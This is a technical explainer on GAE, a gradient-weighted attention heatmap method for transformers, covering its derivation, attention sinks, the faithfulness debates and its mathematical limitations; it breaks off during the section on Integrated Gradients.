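# Gradient-weighted attention maps for transformers: how GAE works and where it misleads

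## What GAE is and which parts of a transformer it reads

Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE) is a method for showing which parts of an input a transformer relied on for a given output. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. With an image classifier, the user supplies a picture and names a class, such as "cat", and GAE returns a heatmap over the picture. The brighter a patch, the more it should have counted towards the model's score for "cat". If the user names "dog" for the same picture, the map changes. With text, GAE shades each word instead of each patch.

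GAE comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (ICCV 2021). It simplifies Transformer attribution, the same researchers' earlier method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). Transformer attribution needs custom code for every kind of layer in the network, whereas GAE needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which can be recorded with a few additions to the attention code.

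The 2021 paper never uses the abbreviation "GAE". Chefer and co-authors adopted it in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), where they trained networks to produce better maps. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) calls the method GenAtt, and *LeGrad* (2024) calls it CheferCAM. Šula's *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) calls it TransMM, probably after the released code, Transformer-MM-Explainability. GAE also stands for two unrelated methods, generalised advantage estimation in reinforcement learning and graph autoencoders.

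GAE is widely used. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, report 4,411 citations across 289 publications in the citation database Web of Science as of 11 August 2026. The wording is ambiguous, but most likely 289 papers cite GAE and other work has cited those papers 4,411 times, so 289 is the safer figure. Cui and Fan list applications well beyond photographs. One model classifies biopsy cores as benign or malignant from micro-ultrasound, another finds missing or repeated stretches of DNA in sequencing data, and researchers have adapted GAE to speech models that detect depression. Cui and Fan are critics of the method and think many of these uses may need rechecking.

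### Tokens and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same network to pictures by cutting each one into square patches and treating every patch as a token. ViT-Base, the Base size of this Vision Transformer, has few enough parts to count.

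A picture of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives HW/P² patches. At the common setting of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, that makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A larger picture with the same patch size gives a longer sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned one of their bigger models at 512 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches. ViT-Base turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra token called CLS (short for "classification") at the front, so a 224 by 224 picture becomes a sequence of 197 tokens. The CLS token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts from the same learned vector every time.

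Attention is the operation that moves content between them. From each token's vector, the model computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with trained matrices: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add up) gives a score for that pair. The value carries the content that a token contributes to others. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole operation takes two lines:

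A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Here d is the length of a key, 64 in ViT-Base. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. If one token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

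The matrix A is the attention map. Each row contains one token's attention weights over every token in the sequence, including itself.

ViT-Base runs 12 of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own trained matrices and attention map. The model joins their outputs end to end and mixes them with one more trained matrix. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, and that many behave in ways related to the structure of the sentence. Two heads in the same layer can therefore have quite different maps for the same picture.

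The heads make up the first half of a layer. The second half is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, so attention is the only place in a ViT where one patch can affect another. A residual connection around each half adds that half's input to its output, so a patch keeps its own content even when its attention weight on itself is almost zero.

ViT-Base has 12 such layers with 12 heads each, so a single picture produces 144 attention maps of 197 by 197 weights, or about 5.6 million weights. GAE has to reduce these to 196 numbers.

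### The class score and its gradient

After the last layer, the classifier takes the CLS token's final vector and ignores the other 196. A trained matrix turns that vector into a score for each class, called a logit. A model for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 logits, and the class with the highest one is the model's answer. A patch can therefore influence the answer only if its content reaches the CLS token, directly or through other patches in earlier layers.

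The gradient of a logit with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the logit changes when that weight changes slightly and the other weights in its map stay fixed. If the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to some weight is 3, raising the weight from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the logit by about 0.03. A negative gradient means that a larger weight would lower the logit. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training, computes the gradients for all 5.6 million attention weights in one backward pass through the network.

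GAE is class-specific because each class has its own logit and so its own gradients. The attention maps are the same whichever class the user asks about. The gradients also reflect parts of the network that the attention maps leave out. As *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out, the gradient covers all the processing after an attention map, including the nonlinear steps and the final classifier.

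A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods, warn that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. Where a score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for something the model depended on. The gradient also measures the effect of changing one attention weight alone, which cannot happen in the running model because every row of A sums to 1, so one weight cannot rise unless others fall.

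### The four steps

GAE runs the picture through the model once, records the attention maps, and computes the gradients for the chosen class. It then does the following:

1. It multiplies every attention weight by its gradient.
2. It sets the negative products to zero.
3. It averages the 12 heads of each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
4. It combines the 12 layer maps, from first to last, into a single table of how much each input token counts for each token at the end.

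The heatmap is the CLS token's row of that table, because the classifier uses no other token. Without the CLS token's own entry, the row has 196 numbers, which go back into their 14 by 14 grid over the picture. Each number covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Smooth contours in a published map come from enlarging the grid and add no finer information about what the model used.

GAE reads only the attention maps and their gradients directly from the model. It accounts for the residual connections in a fixed way that is the same for every picture. It does not record the values or the outputs of the feed-forward networks, but these affect the heatmap indirectly, through the gradients and through the attention maps of later layers, because the model computes each layer's queries and keys from the previous layer's output. GAE requires no training or changes to the model, but it needs access to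 the model's internals, so it can't be used on a model available only through a web service that returns finished answers.

### Faithful and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. A heatmap that neatly covers the cat in an image looks convincing, so it is easy to assume that it is also faithful.

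A map can be faithful to the model without looking right to a doctor, or the reverse. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might learn to recognise one hospital's films by a mark in the corner, because that hospital sends sicker patients. Šula says hospital-specific artefacts like this can let a model reach high accuracy while being dangerous in the clinic. A faithful map for "pneumonia" would highlight the corner, which a doctor would find absurd. A map that highlighted the lungs would look right but hide the fault the doctor most needed to find.

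Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that if the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Even if users make better decisions with the maps than without them, the maps may not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

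Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. They also reject comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object, since the outline records what a person thinks the model should use. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which a researcher can check by removing those parts and running the model again. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which a method fails. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, according to whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task.

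Giving each patch its own number in a heatmap also assumes that the patches contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not commit to it. If a model recognises a bicycle only when it finds two wheels, neither wheel has a separate share of the score for a heatmap to show.

Checking faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks or models.

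## What raw attention maps show and leave out

The simplest way to explain a transformer is to display its raw attention weights. A raw attention map is the matrix A that one head in one layer computes for one input.

As a record of what that head did, the map is exact. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token i as a sum:

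yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is token j's vector as it enters the layer, and αᵢⱼ is token i's attention weight on token j. The function f turns xⱼ into a value vector and multiplies it by the head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads. If the CLS token's weight on a patch is 0.3, the head adds exactly 0.3 times that patch's f(x) to the output. A reader who takes 0.3 as the patch's share in the answer "cat" is misreading the weight.

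Reading 144 maps one at a time is slow, so researchers have built displays for them. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) adapts an existing tool to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and to BERT, a transformer for analysing text. The head view shows the sentence twice, side by side, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it draws on. Thicker lines mean larger weights. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid with one row per layer. For image classifiers, the usual display is the CLS row of the last layer, averaged over the heads and laid over the picture.

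Even an accurate display of a single head is easy to misread. Vig and Belinkov found a GPT-2 head that gives its weight to the previous token almost regardless of what the words are. This head can look as if it tracks grammar, because 42% of its weight goes to words grammatically linked to the current one, the highest share of any head. But neighbouring tokens in their Wikipedia sentences are also linked 42% of the time, so attending to the previous token is enough to produce that figure.

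### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers, many text classifiers used a recurrent network to produce one vector per word and a single attention layer to combine these vectors into one for the classifier. Each text had one set of attention weights, which researchers often showed as a heatmap to explain the prediction. In 2019, three papers examined whether attention weights could justifiably be used this way.

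Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08, for telling hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.47, for finding diabetes in hospital notes. Deleting words one at a time and measuring the effect gave similarly weak agreement. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the gradient correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.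 Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weak agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

In the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was", yet the output was still 0.01, which is firmly negative. Such alternatives were common in most datasets. Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because those classifications depend on a few highly indicative words.

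The second test shows that a different heatmap is often compatible with the same prediction. The original weights may still have contributed to that prediction, and Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer itself might be unlikely to produce the alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights found separately for each text, outside the network, are not a real rival explanation. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weights to one number, so it is not surprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

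They therefore trained complete rival models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the effect was smaller. On film reviews, the rival had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Their attention weights differed by 0.405 on average, on a scale where 0.69 means the two models put weight on entirely different words.

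Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the trained weights contained anything useful. They supplied the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and has to use them to combine its results. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.503 with the rival's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original BiLSTM's weights. The rival's weights also did badly on both sentiment tasks, but they matched the original BiLSTM's on a task about anaemia.

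They also found tasks on which attention hardly mattered. On a news dataset, forcing all weights to be equal lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there reveals little about whether attention explains the model's predictions. They found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. They argued that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one, and that whether this is enough depends on if the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

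Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the experiments closest to GAE in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, which supports reading attention as a measure of importance. But in models that assign weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, zeroing the top sentence's weight left the decision unchanged in more than 80% of texts on all four datasets.

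Next they removed items one at a time until the decision changed, and compared several orders of removal. Some of the models had an encoder, a stage that mixes information between neighbouring words or across the whole text. In all of these, the texts where ordering by gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered the texts where ordering by attention weight did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by weight times gradient, the product GAE starts from, often needed slightly fewer removals still. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed word vectors.

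The three papers' results contradict each other less than their titles do. Trained attention weights contain information about which words matter, but ranking words by weight is an unreliable way to tell which ones a particular prediction depended on. None of the papers tested a transformer with dozens of heads, where every layer mixes the tokens again.

More recently, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested transformers directly in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asking which parts of a supplied text a language model had used for its answer. Averaging the attention weights over all heads and layers did quite poorly for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. In a question about an American football player's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others highlighted seemingly unrelated words.

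Cohen-Wang and colleagues then learned one coefficient per head, using 2,000 training examples and deleting random parts of each one 32 times. With these coefficients, attention weights predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that need at least 32 model runs for every new answer. So the weights contained the information, but a plain average obscured it. The method also beat a baseline that used gradients alone, but the researchers did not compare it with attention times gradient.

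Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head of four running language models. This raised the average weight on these tokens by 16 to 24%. Two of the models performed no differently, one showed signs of getting worse, and in the last the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The study is small, with only two random seeds for some models, and they checked the shift in weights only at a distance of five tokens, while the missing effects on performance concern longer distances. It still suggests that more attention to a token need not mean more influence.

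*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of this debate, seems right to treat attention visualizations as a source of plausible hypotheses about a model, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

### What the weights leave out

Attention weights don't show the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch whose vector f(x) has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a patch whose f(x) has length 2. The first patch contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4, so the first looks four times as bright on the map but contributes a fifth as much.

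Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths, or norms, in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most uneven head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Shorter vectors reduce the contribution of common words like "the", and a raw attention map cannot show this.

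Kobayashi and colleagues propose multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. This accounts for the vector's size but still ignores its direction. If two patches have equal weights and equally long vectors pointing in opposite directions, their contributions cancel, yet both patches would look bright on the map.

A raw map also leaves out the rest of the network. Suppose that in layer 2 a patch of sky takes in content from the patch with the cat's ear, and in layer 12 the CLS token gives the sky patch a weight of 0.4. The layer 12 map highlights the sky, though the content came from the ear. Or suppose that by layer 9 the CLS token already holds enough information to identify the cat. The residual connections carry that information forward, so the layer 12 weights can fall on any patches without affecting the answer much. Methods that combine the layers are designed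 to correct both problems.

The feed-forward networks don't appear in the map either. Dangal and Shakya cite earlier research that found much of the factual knowledge of GPT models in these networks. They conclude that function words matter because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

Raw attention maps also leave out the class, since all classes share the same maps. If an image has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the CLS token gives each animal a total weight of 0.3, a user who asks about either "cat" or "dog" sees the same map with both animals highlighted.

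Attention weights are always positive, so they don't show whether a patch is evidence for or against an answer. Suppose the last layer gives a weight of 0.6 to the dog's muzzle and 0.3 to the cat's ear, so the muzzle appears twice as bright on the map. If the muzzle's vector changes the "cat" logit by −1 per unit of weight and the ear's by +3, the muzzle lowers the logit by 0.6 and the ear raises it by 0.9.

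*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* includes a real restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model correctly judged the review negative, but raw attention marked both phrases as if they supported that verdict. Raw attention was also among the worst of nine methods in the paper's test of whether a method can tell if a word supports or opposes the model's prediction.

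### Attention sinks and registers

Some tokens receive very large attention weights in almost every input. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure was over 97%. They considered this attention uninformative and removed it before their analysis. In BERT, the favoured token is often [SEP], which separates passages of text.

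Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines them as tokens that receive very large weights but carry very little relevant content. A large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink, since one may well be appropriate for a patch on the cat's face.

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces the weights in each row to sum to 1, even when no token in the sequence is relevant to the query. A head can still add almost nothing if it puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector, which acts as the sink. For example, a weight of 0.95 on a vector of length 0.1, with the remaining 0.05 on vectors of length 2, gives an output no longer than about 0.2. Without the sink, the output could be ten times as long.

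Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of BERT support this account. Larger attention weights on [SEP] went with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the token actually contributed little. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weights on [SEP] barely affected BERT's predictions.

Which token becomes the sink depends on the architecture. In language models like GPT-2, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available to all the others. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token also never takes in content from other tokens through attention. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, tokens can draw on later tokens too. The sink moves from step to step, but according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026) it always has the shortest value vector,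 which suggests that the short vector matters more than the position.

Su and colleagues also trace the large weights to unusually large parameters in the feed-forward networks, which produce extreme numbers in a few entries of a token's vector. These make the token's key match almost every query, so the softmax gives it a large weight. The sink then acts as a constant term, adding nearly the same small vector to every token. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit constant term, an extra key and value belonging to no token, the extreme numbers and the sinks disappeared. This is good evidence that sinks provide a constant term that standard attention lacks. It is still unclear how training produces sinks, and in particular why their value vectors shrink.

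In vision transformers, the sinks are often background patches near the edge of the picture. Researchers call them high-norm patches because the vectors passed between layers at these positions are abnormally long, but their value vectors are short. In a raw attention map, they appear as bright spots on empty sky or a bare wall.

Adding a few extra tokens to the input, called registers, clears these spots from the map. Like the CLS token, registers correspond to no part of the picture, and the model learns during training to use them in place of the background patches. Su and colleagues stress that registers move the sink but do not remove it. The heatmap looks cleaner partly because the surplus weight now falls on the registers, which the heatmap doesn't show. In a newer variant that needs no retraining, researchers find the neurons that produce the extreme numbers and shift their output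 to an added token while the model runs.

Not everyone agrees that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes information about the whole input and influences what the model generates. If background patches in an image classifier do the same, a patch of sky that is bright on the heatmap may have contributed to the answer "cat". But the information would have come from elsewhere in the picture, and the heatmap would still direct the reader to the sky.

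## Weighting attention by its gradient

GAE's first step, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, brings in the value vectors and the class, which raw attention maps leave out.

### What the product measures

For a single position i, the head output O = AV is

Oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vⱼ

If Aᵢⱼ rises slightly and nothing else in the sum changes, Oᵢ moves in the direction of Vⱼ. Whether this helps or hurts the chosen class depends on what the rest of the network does with Oᵢ. Let y be the logit of that class. The gradient ∂y/∂Oᵢ is a vector with one number for each entry of Oᵢ (64 in ViT-Base), giving the rate at which y changes with that entry. By the chain rule,

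∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂Oᵢ) · Vⱼ

where the right-hand side is a dot product. Multiplying both sides by the attention weight gives

Aᵢⱼ × ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂Oᵢ) · (AᵢⱼVⱼ)

In this head, token j adds the vector AᵢⱼVⱼ to position i. The product therefore estimates how far the logit would fall if the head left that vector out and the rest of the layer stayed the same. This first-order estimate assumes that the logit keeps changing at its current rate as the weight falls to zero.

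Suppose Vⱼ is a two-entry value vector, (2, 1), and ∂y/∂Oᵢ for "cat" is (0.5, −0.4). The gradient for the attention weight is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a weight of 0.3, token j contributes about 0.18 to the "cat" logit through position i. For "dog", the weight and the value vector are the same, but ∂y/∂Oᵢ might be (−0.5, 0.2), which gives a gradient of −0.8 and a contribution of about −0.24. GAE is class-specific only because ∂y/∂Oᵢ depends on the class.

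The product also takes account of each vector's direction, which Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths ignore.

Multiplying a quantity by its gradient is a general technique called input times gradient. In GAE, the input is the attention map. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers studying the internal mechanisms of networks rediscovered the technique and named it attribution patching.

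The derivation also shows why attention sinks lose much of their brightness. A dot product can't exceed the product of its two vectors' lengths, so a token with a very short value vector has a gradient close to zero. Using a closely related score, *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) found that the [SEP] token in BERT had large attention weights but little attribution. *LeGrad* also reports negligible gradients for register tokens, but without figures.

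But the sink does not always disappear. Suppose again that a sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, and that five patches share the remaining 0.05 equally, each with a value vector of length 2. If ∂y/∂Oᵢ has length 1, the sink's product can be as large as 0.095, while no patch can exceed 0.02. If the sink's value vector points in a direction that favours the class, it will still be the brightest token. *LeGrad* finds such artefacts in GAE's maps. In one picture, GAE highlighted a basket only slightly more than the noise around it, which the paper attributes to GAE's continued use of attention weights.

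### Two heads that disagree

Consider an input with only three tokens, CLS, a and b, and a layer with two heads. These are the CLS rows of the two attention maps, with their gradients for the chosen class:

| | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention weight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Head 1, product** | **0** | **0.30** | **0.20** |
| Head 2, attention weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
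| Head 2, gradient | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Head 2, product** | **0** | **0.10** | **−0.60** |

Averaging the raw weights gives a and b 0.4 each, so a raw attention map shows them as equally important. The products show that token a raises the logit in both heads, while token b raises it by about 0.20 through head 1 and lowers it by about 0.60 through head 2, where b has the largest weight. The sign can differ between heads because each head computes its own value vectors and passes its output through its own part of the mixing matrix.

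In head 1, b has twice the gradient of a, so a unit of attention on b would raise the logit more. But b receives only a third as much attention as a, so its product of attention and gradient is smaller.

Some methods use the gradient alone. *Paying Attention to Attention for Explanation* (Chakraborty, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the attention weights as an explanation, and *LeGrad* uses the positive part of a class score's gradient. In the example, this would rank b above a in head 1. *LeGrad* scored slightly better than GAE in its own paper's deletion tests on an ImageNet classifier, but it also computes a separate class score at every layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether leaving out the attention weight helps.

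### From Grad-CAM to GAE

Weighting a network's internal maps by gradients predates the vision transformer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the idea in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which slide small trained filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where it responds. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, where the grid is 14 by 14 in some standard networks, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in that layer's feature maps. It averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per filter. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero.

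Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to keep only features that support the class. The negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the requested class. They call the averaged gradient a partial linearisation of the network after that layer, so the first-order assumption was already part of their method.

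Chefer and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to ViT for comparison with their own method. They used the CLS rows of the last layer's heads as the feature maps, leaving out the CLS token's own entry. In the two-head example, the average gradient over a and b is 0.75 for head 1 and −0.25 for head 2. Token a then gets 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40, and b gets 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. Grad-CAM correctly ranks a above b, but it applies the same average gradient to every token in a head. GAE keeps a separate gradient for each attention weight, so it can show when a head's attention to one patch helps while its attention to another hurts.

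Researchers first used attention times gradient in text models to rank heads, according to Hao and colleagues. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig scored each head by the absolute value of its attention multiplied by the gradient of the loss, averaged over examples, to find heads that could be removed. The same year, Serrano and Smith used attention times gradient to rank words in their deletion experiments. Hao and colleagues then applied a more elaborate version to individual pairs of tokens to trace how BERT combines the words of a sentence.

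Transformer attribution, which Chefer and colleagues first published in December 2020, instead multiplies the gradient by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to each attention weight. LRP starts at the class score with a relevance of 1 and works backwards, dividing each number's relevance among the inputs that produced it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2.

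Transformers make this division difficult. A residual connection adds two vectors. If one contributes 100 to an entry and the other −99, the entry is 1, but LRP passes back relevances of 100 and −99. The total is still right, but the individual relevances can grow without limit. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, and the simple rule doesn't preserve even the total in that case. Chefer and colleagues solved both problems by rescaling the relevances, and kept only positive contributions in layers whose activations can be negative.

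They then measured what the gradient added and found a modest improvement on these tests. They replaced the gradient with the attention weight, kept the LRP relevance, and compared the resulting maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 pictures. Without the gradient, mIoU fell from 61.95 to 59.88. This measure is the area that the highlighted region and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the data. Deletion tests also favored the gradient, which helps answer the objection Jacovi and Goldberg would raise, that outlines test only whether a map is plausible. When the researchers masked the most relevant pixels first, average accuracy was 17.03% with the gradient and 18.23% without it, where a lower figure means that the map was better at finding important pixels.

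Another comparison shows the gradient's effect on class-specificity more clearly. Chefer and colleagues masked the least relevant pixels first, a test in which higher scores are better. Plain LRP scored 43.49 for both the predicted and the correct class, while transformer attribution scored 54.16 for the predicted class and 55.04 for the correct one. LRP's maps barely depend on the class in practice, so the gradient is probably responsible for the difference.

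GAE replaces the LRP relevance with the attention weight itself. This avoids the custom code that LRP needs for every layer, and Chefer and colleagues found that LRP hardly changed the results. On LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, adding LRP back to GAE changed each of four deletion scores by at most 0.83 points and made three of them slightly worse.

Dropping LRP also made the product easier to interpret. An attention weight times its gradient is a first-order contribution to the logit, but an LRP relevance already estimates a contribution before it is multiplied by the gradient. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that basic LRP is equivalent to input times gradient in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero. Multiplying that relevance by the gradient would count the gradient twice. Transformer attribution uses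 a modified LRP in a different kind of network, so the equivalence isn't exact, but its product has no equally simple interpretation.

### Weights that must sum to 1

Each gradient assumes that one attention weight changes alone, which the softmax rules out. The consequence for GAE follows from a short derivation.

Let gⱼ be the gradient for token j in one row of A, and suppose the weights in that row change by small amounts δⱼ. The weights sum to 1 before and after, so the changes sum to 0. To first order, the logit changes by Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ. Now add the same constant c to every gradient in the row:

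Σⱼ (gⱼ + c)δⱼ = Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ + c Σⱼ δⱼ = Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

Adding a constant c to every gradient gⱼ doesn't change the predicted effect of any shift of attention the model could make, but it does change GAE's map, because the products become Aⱼ(gⱼ + c).

In head 1 of the example, subtracting 0.5 from the gradients turns (0, 0.5, 1.0) into (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Moving 0.1 of the attention from a to b raises the logit by 0.05 with either set of gradients. But the products of attention and gradient change from (0, 0.30, 0.20) to (−0.10, 0, 0.10), so token a, which had scored higher than b, now scores zero.

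Such constants occur in real models. Many transformers, including ViT, add the same trained bias vector u to every token's value vector. Because the attention weights in each row sum to 1, this adds exactly u to Oᵢ, whatever the individual weights are. Adding u after the attention step instead would therefore leave the network's output the same for every input. But it would change every gradient in row i by (∂y/∂Oᵢ) · u, so GAE would produce a different map.

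Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a rule against this, called implementation invariance. If two networks produce the same output for every input, an explanation method should give the same attributions for both. They criticised LRP for breaking this rule, and by the derivation above GAE breaks it too. The derivation doesn't show how much the maps of trained models would change, which depends on the size of the bias terms.

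One way to remove the constant is to take the gradient before the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) writes out the softmax's derivative, which accounts for the competition between tokens: raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. Let Sᵢⱼ be the scaled score that the softmax turns into Aᵢⱼ. Applying the derivative to the class logit gives

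∂y/∂Sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ − ḡᵢ)

where ḡᵢ is the average of the row's gradients, weighted by attention. Adding a constant raises gᵢⱼ and ḡᵢ equally, so the result stays the same. For head 1, ḡᵢ is 0.5 and the result is (−0.10, 0, 0.10).

The two calculations correspond to different experiments. GAE's 0.30 for token a estimates what happens if a's vector is removed and nothing replaces it. Serrano and Smith instead set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. In head 1, removing a this way changes the weights to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The head's first-order contribution, the sum of weights times gradients, stays at 0.5. Removing b gives (0.25, 0.75, 0) and lowers the contribution to 0.375. GAE ranks a above b in this head, but when the other weights are rescaled, only removing b changes the contribution. GAE's products therefore estimate what a token's content adds, not what the model would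 do if it attended elsewhere.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The first-order estimate also depends on the logit changing at a steady rate. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so input times gradient gives x no credit, even though setting x to 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, could affect a patch in a transformer when the model already has more than enough evidence for "cat".

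Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the gradients at every point between a baseline x′, which represents the absence of the input, and the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

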